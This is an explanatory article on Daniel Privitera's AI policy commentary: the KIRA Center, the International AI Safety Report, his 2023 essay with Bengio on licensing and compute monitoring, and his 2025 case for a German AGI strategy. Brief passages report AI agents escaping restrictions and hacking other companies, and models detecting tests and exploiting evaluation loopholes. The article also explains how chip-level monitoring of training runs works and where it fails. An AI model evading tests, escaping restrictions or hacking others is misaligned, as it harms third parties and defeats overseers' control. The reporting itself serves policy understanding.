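# Daniel Privitera's public commentary on frontier AI risk

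## Who Daniel Privitera is and what he has published

Daniel Privitera founded and directs the KIRA Center, a small AI policy think tank in Berlin. He was lead writer of the first *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed survey of evidence on what advanced AI can do and what harm it may cause. He was also a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Since 2023 he has written and spoken under his own name about what governments should do, usually with a co-author and mostly with Germany in mind.

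Privitera writes about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Privitera and Schnitzer (2025) use the term in *Eine Strategie für das KI-Zeitalter* ("A strategy for the AI age"), would equal or surpass people in nearly all cognitive tasks. All such models need compute, meaning chips and data centres, both for training, which builds the model, and for inference, which is running the finished model. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model's abilities.

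### The KIRA Center and the Code of Practice

KIRA is short for a German name that means "centre for AI risks and impacts". It is a charitable limited company, and its first financial year began in March 2023, according to Lobbyregister (2024), the public register of organisations that lobby the German parliament and government. The latest dated record of Privitera's post is a register entry of 30 June 2026, which names him as managing director (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). It also lists him, Anton Leicht and Philip Fox as the three people who lobby for KIRA.

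KIRA received between €170,001 and €180,000 in donations in 2025, about two thirds of it from the GTR Foundation, and reported no public grants above €10,000. It spent between €110,001 and €120,000 on lobbying that year, compared with €20,001 to €30,000 in the ten months to December 2023.

KIRA's 2026 entry in the Lobbyregister sets out three aims. The first is a German AI security institute, a state body that would test and study advanced AI and advise the government, as Britain's has done since 2023. It would do research but have no regulatory powers. The federal government would own it as a company, and it would be exempt from the rule that bars publicly funded bodies from paying staff more than federal employees. The stated purpose is to strengthen state capacity, meaning the government's own expertise, staff and institutions for understanding AI and acting on it. The second aim is more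 German compute, with faster planning permission and better-protected data centres. The third concerns the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Early drafts dealt only with narrow systems such as driver assistance, and KIRA pressed for binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Negotiators added such duties in December 2023, and KIRA then urged the German government to vote for the Act. It is unknown how much KIRA's lobbying contributed.

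During that dispute Privitera, then also a doctoral candidate at Oxford, gave an interview. The headline of Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) quotes him as saying, "We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models". The EU later took much the same approach in the Code of Practice, which explains in practical terms what the Act requires of providers of general-purpose models. Privitera was a vice-chair for the Code's safety and security chapter, according to *Daniel Privitera*, an undated speaker biography on the website of a Berlin AI conference.

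The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the law. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". A developer of such a model must write a framework setting out which levels of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches them. For each model, it must look for severe risks, including help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It then tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if it is not. The developer must also protect the weights against theft, send the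 EU's AI Office a report on the model, monitor the model after release, and report serious incidents. The chapter leaves much to developers' judgement, since each company sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for this report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the countries attending agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. Governments and international bodies nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content.

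Privitera's role has changed between editions of the report. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024), published in May 2024, lists him as lead writer. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, lists him as the only lead writer among 96 contributing experts. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl then took over as lead writers. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter update from October 2025, lists him in the writing group as "Interim Lead 2026". The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). It credits him as Special Adviser to the Chair for the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and as a consultant after that (Bengio, Clare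 and colleagues, 2026). He seems to have helped set up the second edition and handed it on before most of the writing. Biographies that call him "a lead writer" are right about the interim version and the first edition, but do not describe his role in the current one.

The 2026 edition sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use, or misuse, is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Malfunctions are failures of the systems themselves, from everyday unreliability to loss of control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make up their own minds. The first edition used the same three groups but put more into them, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition omits those four to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier.

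The evidence on misuse is uneven. Bengio and colleagues find that scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI are well documented, although nobody has good data on how common they are. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but defenders can use the same ability, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which side gains more. The main evidence on biological weapons is indirect. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon. This does not show that a novice could succeed, since they would also need materials and equipment, and Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to judge how much of an obstacle these still are.

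Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. As of late 2025, the writers judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The same edition also reports that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes that judgement less certain because a test could miss a dangerous ability.

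The pace of AI progress has made the report hard to keep current. Writing on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3. Bengio had to add a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. The updates between editions are meant to address this problem. In the foreword to the first update, Bengio wrote that the field moves too fast for one publication a year.

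The October 2025 update reported that leading systems could complete, half of the time, software tasks that take a person more than two hours, up from 18 minutes a year before. The 2026 edition, which counts only tasks that agents complete reliably, puts the figure at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes. Both figures are now well out of date. The 2026 edition rests on evidence published before December 2025, and the best agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible in the years to 2030. Acceleration could happen if AI begins to speed up AI research.

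### Why the report and the articles need different readings

Neither full edition recommends specific policies. The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. It does not recommend either course. Both editions also state that the text does not represent the views of any particular individual in the writing group, which included Privitera in January 2025. A lead writer has a good deal of influence over emphasis and wording, but the text had to be acceptable to a large group of contributors who disagree on major questions, so it would be a mistake to quote it as Privitera's opinion.

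Unlike the report, Privitera's articles take positions. *Eine Strategie für das KI-Zeitalter* argues that Germany should act now and lists what it should build. It also says that experts think AGI is possible within a few years, without naming them or giving a reference. That is normal for a two-page editorial but would not be acceptable in the report. The articles are therefore useful for learning what Privitera wants, but the report is a better guide to how strong the evidence is.

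Privitera has few signed publications outside the report. The first was a November 2023 essay in the American magazine *Time*, where he and Bengio argued that progress in AI need not come at the expense of safety or democracy. The interview on the AI Act followed that month. A year later, Privitera and Leicht (2024) complained in *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI* that Germany was responding to AI with less determination than other countries. The 2025 editorial with Monika Schnitzer, a Munich economist who chairs the German government's Council of Economic Experts, appeared in the economic policy journal *Wirtschaftsdienst*. That September he gave a twenty-minute keynote in Berlin, listed in the programme as *Towards a Better Environment for Frontier AI in Europe* (Bitkom, 2025). Bitkom is the trade association of Germany's digital industry.

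| Date | Form and outlet | Co-author | What is free to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Essay, *Time* | Yoshua Bengio | Full text |
| 24 November 2023 | Interview, Table.Media | None | Headline and first question |
| 21 October 2024 | Opinion article, Table.Media (Privitera and Leicht) | Anton Leicht | Opening lines |
| 25 July 2025 | Editorial, *Wirtschaftsdienst* (Privitera and Schnitzer) | Monika Schnitzer | Full text, in German |
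| 16 September 2025 | Keynote, Berlin (Bitkom) | None | Title only |

Privitera co-wrote both of the texts that are publicly available in full, and little more than a headline and a title is available from the two occasions when he spoke alone. His signature on a joint article is good evidence that he was willing to defend all of it in public, but it does not show who had the idea, who wrote which paragraph, or what either author gave up to reach agreement. For instance, an economist may well have shaped the passages on industry in the 2025 editorial, but the text does not credit individual passages. A point that recurs with different co-authors is safer to attribute to him, because Bengio, Leicht and Schnitzer come from different fields and are unlikely to have brought it to him independently.

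Privitera runs KIRA and is responsible for its work in a general way, but he did not write everything it publishes. In March 2025, KIRA sent four federal ministries and offices an article arguing for a German AI security institute, *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht, 2025), which Privitera did not sign. He did put his name to the same demand in *Wirtschaftsdienst* four months later. Nothing comparable links him to *Europe 2031*, which a speaker biography, *Dr Philip Fox*, lists among Fox's co-authored works.

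## The 2023 essay with Yoshua Bengio in Time

In *How We Can Have AI Progress Without Sacrificing Safety or Democracy*, which *Time* published around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, Bengio and Privitera argue that governments can pursue progress, safety and democratic participation together, and propose four policy goals for doing so.

### Three values and a trilemma

Progress here means more capable AI and its benefits. Safety means avoiding serious harm. Democratic participation means that the public, not only the companies that build AI, has a say in how it develops. Bengio and Privitera want all three, and they think anyone who pursues just one will do damage.

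Privitera and Bengio call the problem the "Transformative Technology Trilemma", a name they take from the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on new ways for large groups to make decisions about technology. Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched the project with a white paper that describes three ways societies go wrong. "Capitalist acceleration" leaves development to the market and gives up safety for progress. The white paper's example is start-ups that use gene editing on pathogens. "Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation for safety. It lets only a few companies or states develop advanced technology and tends towards mass surveillance. "Shared stagnation" gives up progress for participation, so society goes without things it needs, such as nuclear power and new medicines.

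The white paper describes how rival camps think without trying to prove them right. Siddarth and colleagues want a fourth path that serves all three goals. They accept that some trade-offs will remain, and want people to settle these based on actual outcomes and public preferences.

Bengio and Privitera reply that the conflict is partly "false polarization". They argue that people who want faster progress, people who fear a catastrophe and people who fear corporate power have come to treat one another as opponents, and so overlook policies that all of them could support. By calling the conflict only partly false, they allow for some real disagreement, though how much depends on the policies themselves.

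### The risks behind the proposals

The essay names three dangers: bioterrorism, automated cyberwarfare, and AI that escapes human control. Bengio and Privitera write that human-level AI might arrive before 2030, but their case does not depend on that date. A system for inspecting AI development would take years to build, so even a modest chance of human-level AI by 2030 was a reason to start in 2023.

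Bengio had gone further in an essay he wrote alone that September, *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), which warned of superhuman AI within a few years. The joint essay does not commit Privitera to that view.

In 2023 the evidence for these dangers was mostly about what AI might help people do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-wrote and the *Time* essay links to, noted that AI systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals and scan software for weaknesses. This made misuse plausible but did not show that an attacker could carry out a plan.

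There is now more direct evidence on cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The agent had escaped OpenAI's restrictions, so the incident is relevant to two of the essay's three dangers. It was still far from cyberwarfare or a system that nobody can stop.

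### Four policy goals

The first goal is to promote beneficial uses of existing AI. A hospital or school can benefit from today's models without anyone building a more dangerous one, so this kind of progress sacrifices little safety. But it may require much more than access to AI. Ho and colleagues warn that access does not do much for poorer societies unless they also have the education, infrastructure and local businesses to use it. The goal also offers little to people for whom progress means more capable models.

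The second goal, research on trustworthy AI, is the easiest for all sides to accept, because a system that reliably does what people intend is both safer and more useful. The difficulties are practical. Ho and colleagues worry that companies might not give an international safety research project enough access to their models, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could do the most good.

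The third goal is democratic oversight of AI, and the fourth is monitoring its development. Bengio and Privitera also call for an effort to map the risks, which the *International AI Safety Report* later resembled. Ho and colleagues describe a similar effort, a commission modelled on the UN's climate panel, and explain why it would be harder to run for AI. The climate panel's latest assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might also try to distort the findings to suit their own interests.

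### How monitoring, licensing and testing would work together

Bengio and Privitera use the example of a training run on 20,000 chips in North Korea. Other governments would want to know about it before the model was ready. Compute monitoring would let them detect a large run under way, licensing would require developers to get permission for such runs, and outsiders would carry out mandatory tests. The three measures depend on each other, because without monitoring only honest developers would apply for a licence, and without outside tests the regulator would have to rely on developers' claims about what a model can do.

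The essay links to a technical proposal for the monitoring part. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a system with three components:

- Software built into each advanced chip saves a copy of the model weights in its memory at random moments. It also records a short code, called a hash, that matches only that copy.
- The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors check that this record really would have produced the saved weights.
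- Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip, because one incriminating chip is enough. Suppose that a run uses a share *q* of all the chips under inspection, and that each chip in the run has a chance *c* of holding a recent copy of the weights. To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors must examine at least *n* chips, picked at random, while it lasts:

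*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *qc*)

For the essay's example, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at the speed Shavit assumes would take about 74 days to perform 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly fifty times the training compute of Google's 2022 model PaLM. If there are 10 million chips in the world, *q* is 0.002. Shavit's other assumptions make *c* about 0.95. A 90% chance of detection then requires about 1,200 inspections over the 74 days, or 6,000 a year. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so six inspectors would be enough.

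Smaller runs are much harder to find. Shavit estimates that finding runs of about 10²⁵ operations, with faster chips, would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number needed also grows with the world's stock of chips.

North Korea fits this scheme poorly. Shavit assumes a developer who will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later tested nuclear weapons openly. It would probably refuse to let inspectors in. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, which is useful to know but does not stop the training run. Against such a government, the scheme would depend mostly on chip tracking. That is feasible because few companies make the most advanced chips, but Shavit notes that hundreds of thousands of chips had already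 been sold. Many of these lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all.

There are other gaps. The chip software cannot reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption. Once a dangerous model exists, people can copy its weights without detection. Thresholds also age quickly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a result that takes 20,000 chips today would take 2,000 in two years and 200 in four. Monitoring can therefore buy time at the frontier, but it cannot keep a given ability out of reach for good. (Privitera's 2025 editorial treats compute quite differently, as something Germany needs more of.)

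Bengio and Privitera argue that these measures would make a later pause easier. In March 2023 Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, but no government had the means to enforce one. With licensing in place, a regulator could stop issuing licences for runs above a certain size, and monitoring would show whether developers obeyed. Shavit adds that rival companies or countries that would all prefer to slow down may carry on because they cannot tell whether the others have stopped. The measures would therefore be useful even to people who disagree about whether a pause is needed, since the proposals leave that decision until there is better evidence.

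### Do governments have to choose?

"We do not have to choose", Bengio and Privitera write. Their four goals are compatible, which counts against the idea that every gain for one value is a loss for another, but it does not show that the values never conflict. A government can fund both medical AI and safety research and give up only money. But when it refuses to license a promising model, it puts safety ahead of progress, and people who would have benefited from that model lose something.

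Licensing could also concentrate power. Large companies can afford lawyers and months of testing more easily than new competitors can. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, made this objection to American plans for vetting models in 2026, warning of a "competitive moat that protects incumbents". The James Madison Institute, another free-market group, was more worried that if a company cannot earn money from a model until the government approves it, officials can demand concessions in return, including limits on the model's output. Concentrated power is also a danger in the trilemma, where "authoritarian technocracy" begins when a society lets only a few organisations develop advanced technology.

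Bengio and Privitera respond by calling for democratic oversight, in which the public controls the most powerful systems through institutions accountable to it. Bengio's solo essay helps explain why he, at least, does not see licensing as the main threat. In a passage quoted by the Journal of Democracy, he warns that "a few individuals controlling superhuman AIs" would have more power than anyone in history. Frontier models are so expensive that power may become concentrated in a few companies with or without licensing, and licensing at least gives elected governments some control over them.

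This is a good answer to the complaint that licensing would concentrate power where none was concentrated before. It is a weaker answer to the James Madison Institute, because a regulator controlled by a president or minister could abuse its position. Much would depend on who appoints the regulator, whether it publishes its reasons, and whether courts can overrule it.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and change the model. Limits on publication take that freedom away from researchers, small companies and hobbyists. Bengio and Privitera reply that democratising AI should mean democratic oversight of the technology rather than access for everyone. They compare this to nuclear policy, which citizens can vote on without having uranium at home.

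The Collective Intelligence Project's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* gives this reply some support. It distinguishes between democratising the use of AI, its development, its benefits and its governance, and argues that the first two will achieve little without investment in the other two. But it counts use and development as forms of democratisation in themselves. Someone who gains a vote on AI policy but can no longer modify a model still loses one kind of participation.

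There is a strong case for accepting that loss with the most dangerous models, because nobody can take back weights once they are public. But accepting it means choosing to put safety ahead of some participation. The slogan is true in a weaker sense, because governments do not have to abandon any of the three values and can do a good deal for all of them before they reach the hard trade-offs.

### The proposals and the rules of late 2026

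The European Union has come closest to what the essay proposes. Developers must tell the European Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, request access to models to evaluate them, and require safety measures. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

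This is still not licensing, because a company does not need the Commission's permission to start a training run, and outside testing happens only if the Commission asks for it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for when talks are not enough. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

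*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report in October that the EU's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, and some argue that its research exemption covers testing before release. If they are right, the Act has a gap at the stage Bengio and Privitera most wanted governments to watch.

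The United States relies on a voluntary scheme. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gives the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, the loudest objection to that draft was that it would slow American developers in the race with China. In this case, at least, people in government and industry thought they did have to choose between progress and safety, and the government gave up 60 days of early access for the sake of progress.

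The order does not create a mandatory licence, and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully create one without authority from Congress. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot easily check who is right. If the Center is right, the United States now has a form of licensing without the public oversight that Bengio and Privitera wanted alongside it.

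No binding global rules govern the training of frontier models, and no international body inspects chips in the way Shavit describes. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was still calling for progress towards a treaty on uncontrollable AI, Common Dreams reported. Ho and colleagues had anticipated in 2023 that states might stay out of an agreement because they expected others to cheat in secret, or because inspections could expose their own secrets to rivals. They suggest making access to AI technology or chips conditional on joining. That could persuade countries that depend on imports, but it gives less leverage over the United States and China, which build most of the frontier models.

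## The 2025 case for a German AGI strategy

In mid-2025 Privitera turned from global rules to what Germany should do about AGI, and wrote two articles on the subject with Monika Schnitzer. The longer one appeared on 16 June in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), one of Germany's main national newspapers. *Eine Strategie für das KI-Zeitalter*, an editorial in *Wirtschaftsdienst*, followed in July.

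### The argument and the comparison with Covid

In a FAZ editorial, Privitera and Schnitzer write that AGI may arrive within about four years. They argue that Germany should act now because it is unprepared even if AGI takes ten to twenty years. They say it lacks an overall plan, enough computing capacity, and institutions that can keep up. They also criticize the German government for treating AI as one digital topic among many. If this continues, they expect Germany to lose competitiveness and become permanently dependent on countries that write the rules without it.

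They compare the situation with January 2020, just before Covid spread around the world, to argue that the time to prepare for something that grows exponentially is while it still looks small. Germany confirmed its first case that month, and by late March the authorities had closed schools and most shops.

Bitkom's *Make AGI preparedness a national priority*, a position paper from July 2026, draws the same parallel and cites figures from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by the time a professional would need for them. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and the end of 2025, but about every three months when measured from 2024. Over a four-year parliamentary term, the slower rate multiplies the length by about 116 and the faster one by about 65,000, so a government that plans for the wrong rate will be badly wrong within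 one term.

The comparison has other weaknesses. In January 2020 the virus already existed, doctors in China were treating patients, and epidemiologists understood how infections spread. Nobody has a comparable account of how longer software tasks lead to AGI. January 2020 is also a convenient choice because the warnings turned out to be right. In 2009 Germany bought tens of millions of doses of swine flu vaccine, and most went unused. But a country can buy masks and tests in weeks, while a power line or a data centre takes years to build, so an early start matters more for AI than it did for Covid if the warning is right.

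### Chips, and what it takes to run AI

The editorial's first priority is computing power. JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre, has about 24,000 GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. Privitera and Schnitzer compare this with the several hundred thousand that large American technology companies already had, and with Stargate, a project to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States. They welcome Germany's plan for an "AI gigafactory" with 100,000 GPUs but consider it far from sufficient.

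These figures leave little doubt that Germany was far behind, but they do not show exactly how far. JUPITER is a single research machine, whereas the American numbers cover whole companies. GPU counts do not reflect differences between generations of chips, and Stargate's $500 billion is planned spending. Privitera and Schnitzer do not say how many GPUs would be enough.

They want this capacity for inference as well as training. If offices, factories, hospitals and schools come to depend on AI, the models will have to run every day. As a rule of thumb, training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens (fragments of words) takes about 6*ND* operations, and processing *T* tokens once the model is in use takes about 2*NT*. The two are equal when *T* is three times *D*. Suppose a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 45 million people in Germany then use 10,000 tokens a day each. After 100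 days, running the model would have taken as much compute as training it, and the demand would continue. So even a country that never trains a frontier model needs to own or rent a great deal of compute.

Privitera and Schnitzer want Germany to run advanced AI systems at home, as independently as possible of foreign cloud providers. In June 2026, according to Bitkom, the American government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic responded by shutting both down completely for a time. Any German hospital or ministry that relied on them would have lost them overnight, which supports the case for independence. But German data centres would not have helped, because Germany did not have the weights. Domestic chips protect a country only if it also has models to run on them, either its own or ones whose weights it is free to use.

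Schnitzer addressed this problem that same month in a conference interview, which F.A.Z. Konferenzen printed in an advertising supplement. She said Europe could not currently develop frontier models and would need "quite some time" to catch up, if it could at all. Until then, she said, it should secure access to the best models by contract, though she admitted this was not trivial. The export order suggests securing access may be harder than she indicated, since a contract with an American company does not bind the American government.

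In the same interview, a year after the two articles, Schnitzer put Europe's share of the world's compute at 5%, against 20% of economic output. For Germany, Bitkom cites studies that forecast investment shortfalls of tens of billions of euros, by 2028 according to the consultancy Deloitte and by 2030 according to Philip Fox and colleagues at KIRA. Neither figure includes the cost of training frontier models in Germany. Bitkom calculates that the federal government planned to spend just over €1 billion of its €555 billion budget on non-military AI. Bitkom's members would profit from more spending, and KIRA is Privitera's organisation, so neither is a neutral source. Still, nobody in this debate seems to think that Germany has enough compute.

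More chips also need more electricity. Privitera and Schnitzer expect AI's power consumption to rise steeply even if the technology becomes more efficient, and data centres need a very stable supply. They therefore ask the government to rebuild the grid, find suitable sites and speed up permits. A year later, Bitkom asked for almost the same measures, plus special zones for data centres. The government has adopted a data-centre strategy, but Bitkom thinks closing the gap will take at least a "highly ambitious" version of it.

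### Why stolen weights are a security problem

Privitera and Schnitzer write that the theft of a model is more than a loss of data, because the thief can immediately use the model for military, political or economic purposes. They add that probably no existing data centre is adequately protected against state-backed attackers.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which may run to hundreds of millions of euros, and needs only enough chips for inference. The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, because a company can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts only while the model runs on machines it controls. The thief can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the company cannot get the copy back. Guarding the building and its network therefore matters for national security as well as for the company's business.

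This complicates the rest of the editorial, because every site that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, so building many data centres for inference gives thieves more places to steal them from. Privitera and Schnitzer respond that security must be part of every new project from the start. That is sensible, but it makes building slower and more expensive, and they do not discuss how to weigh security against the speed they also want.

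Germany does not build frontier models, so for now the models that could be stolen there would mostly be foreign ones that American companies might host on German soil. Those companies have good reason to ask how well a German site can protect their weights before sending them. Strong security could therefore help Germany get access to the models it cannot build.

### Factories, data and a "third pole"

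The editorial's second priority is to build on Germany's strengths. Privitera and Schnitzer believe that hardly any other country can turn AI-generated ideas into physical products as efficiently as Germany. They call the coming supply of machine reasoning "intelligence on demand" and argue that even if the strongest models come from the United States, someone still has to make things with them.

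This argument rests on sound economics. When one input to production becomes cheap, the inputs that remain scarce become more valuable. If AI makes it easy to design medical devices, the money may go to the companies that can build and test them. But this helps Germany only if manufacturing skill stays scarce and German firms have more of it than their rivals.

People in the industry disagree about that. At the June 2026 conference Christoph Schell, the head of the robot maker Kuka, said that Germany was "not even close" to being competitive in AI and robotics, and that it had about twelve months before its opportunity started to shrink. He pointed out that a human-like hand and arm has 27 joints, while Kuka's best-selling robot has seven. German engineers should be well suited to closing that gap, but suppliers of very small joints are emerging in China, at much lower prices than in Japan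 or Korea. Sven Parusel of Agile Robots, a Munich start-up, was more hopeful. He agreed that Germany could no longer catch up in purely digital AI, but thought that combining precise mechanics with software was still a German strength.

Industrial data is the other asset. German companies hold detailed records of how machines and processes behave. Privitera and Schnitzer want them to use these records to train specialised models for production, logistics and energy use. The records could be valuable because developers of general models cannot collect them from the internet. It is less clear whether there is enough data for robots. Parusel estimated that AI for the physical world had 100,000 times less training material than language models. According to Bitkom, 69% of German companies say that data protection rules make it hard to train AI on large, high-quality datasets.

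The government has taken up at least part of this idea. In October 2026 it signed a declaration of intent with the American chip company NVIDIA to develop AI models for industry (Daws, 2026, *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin*). The plan builds on the strengths that Privitera and Schnitzer describe, but NVIDIA is the kind of foreign supplier they do not want Germany to depend on too heavily. Still, they write in the editorial that the goal is "not autarky, but the ability to act", and they ask for reliable supplies of chips, negotiated together with European partners.

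In the editorial, Privitera and Schnitzer note that German universities train excellent AI researchers, but too many of them leave. They propose keeping these researchers with computing resources, capital, help in founding companies and friendlier regulation. Lack of funding is a large part of the problem. Bitkom reports that German AI start-ups received €13.2 billion between 2013 and 2024, compared with €470 billion in the United States.

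Since Germany cannot match such sums alone, Privitera and Schnitzer propose in the FAZ that democratic middle powers form a "third pole" beside the United States and China. The editorial calls for joint projects and standards with democratic partners. In 2026 the German AI company Aleph Alpha took a step in that direction by joining forces with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. But the third pole would start small. F.A.Z. Konferenzen values Mistral, the French company on which many of Europe's hopes rest, at about $14 billion, compared with more than $850 billion for OpenAI. A third pole of this size could set standards, bargain over chips and build good industrial models, but it would struggle to rival the best American systems.

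### Which dangers the two articles name

In the FAZ, Privitera and Schnitzer warn of cyberattacks, job losses and a complete loss of control over AI. In the editorial, they mention risks "from disinformation campaigns to AI-assisted cyberattacks" but leave out job losses and loss of control.

These omissions may not mean much, because the wording introduces examples rather than a full list, the editorial is only two pages long, and the articles appeared weeks apart. The editorial also doesn't seem to simply leave out whatever might sound like science fiction to economists, since it omits job losses too, the danger economists know best.

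The omission still changes the argument, because someone who reads only the editorial will find a programme for making Germany richer, safer from hackers and less dependent on others. More chips, better grids and faster permits do nothing to keep AI under human control, and could speed up the development of systems that are hard to control. Of the editorial's measures, only the proposed AI security institute is likely to work on that problem. The 2023 essay, by contrast, treated large concentrations of compute as something for governments to monitor.

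Loss of control has since become easier to raise in German business circles. Bitkom's paper lists it among the dangers of AGI, along with AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and mass manipulation, although its six main recommendations are mostly about competitiveness.

Schnitzer was more optimistic about jobs in a 2026 interview. She said that workers' fears should be taken seriously but may prove unfounded if companies use the labour that AI frees up to develop new products instead of only cutting costs. She worried more that people who feel overrun would refuse to use AI at work. Nothing in the interview links Privitera to these views.

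### How soon, and does it matter?

Four years from June 2025 is 2029, which is earlier than most forecasts. Bitkom collects several of them, including a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues; the median on Metaculus, a crowd forecasting website; and the estimate in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (2025) by Negele, Juijn and colleagues.

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | When |
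|---|---|---|
| Privitera and Schnitzer, June 2025 | Equal or surpass people in nearly all cognitive tasks | Possibly by about 2029 |
| Grace and colleagues, early 2024 | Beat people at every task, physical ones included | 25% chance by the early 2030s, 50% by the 2040s |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A demanding list that includes general robotics | 50% chance by early 2033 |
| Negele and colleagues, December 2025 | Match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausible between 2030 and 2040, with some chance of an earlier date |

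Different definitions explain only some of the spread. The Metaculus and survey definitions both require physical as well as cognitive abilities, yet the survey reaches 50% only in the 2040s. The survey is also more than two years older, and AI has improved quickly since then, so the two groups may disagree less about the pace of progress than their dates suggest. Each group may also be unrepresentative in its own way. People who forecast AI on Metaculus in their free time, for example, are probably unusually impressed by it. Bitkom comes to much the same conclusion as Negele and colleagues, that AGI is plausible between 2030 and 2040 or even sooner.

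A looser definition of AGI would move the date up to the present. According to Becker's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that people would look back on the company's new model as the beginning of AGI.

German sceptics object to this looseness, among other things. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, points out in its September 2025 briefing *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* that AGI has no agreed definition and no test. It adds that companies tend to define the term in ways that attract investors. Andreas Dengel of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's talk of a "singularity" in his opinion piece *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*.

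The briefing also disputes that larger models, more data and more compute will lead to AGI by themselves. The "scaling laws" that link size to performance seem to hold only within a certain range, and are not laws of nature. Developers have already used most of the good training text. Critics doubt that scaling can give models causal reasoning, goals of their own, or the ability to apply knowledge from one field in another. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt, writes in the briefing that current systems lack common sense and fail at anything new. He wants to combine them with symbolic reasoning, in which a program follows explicit logical rules.

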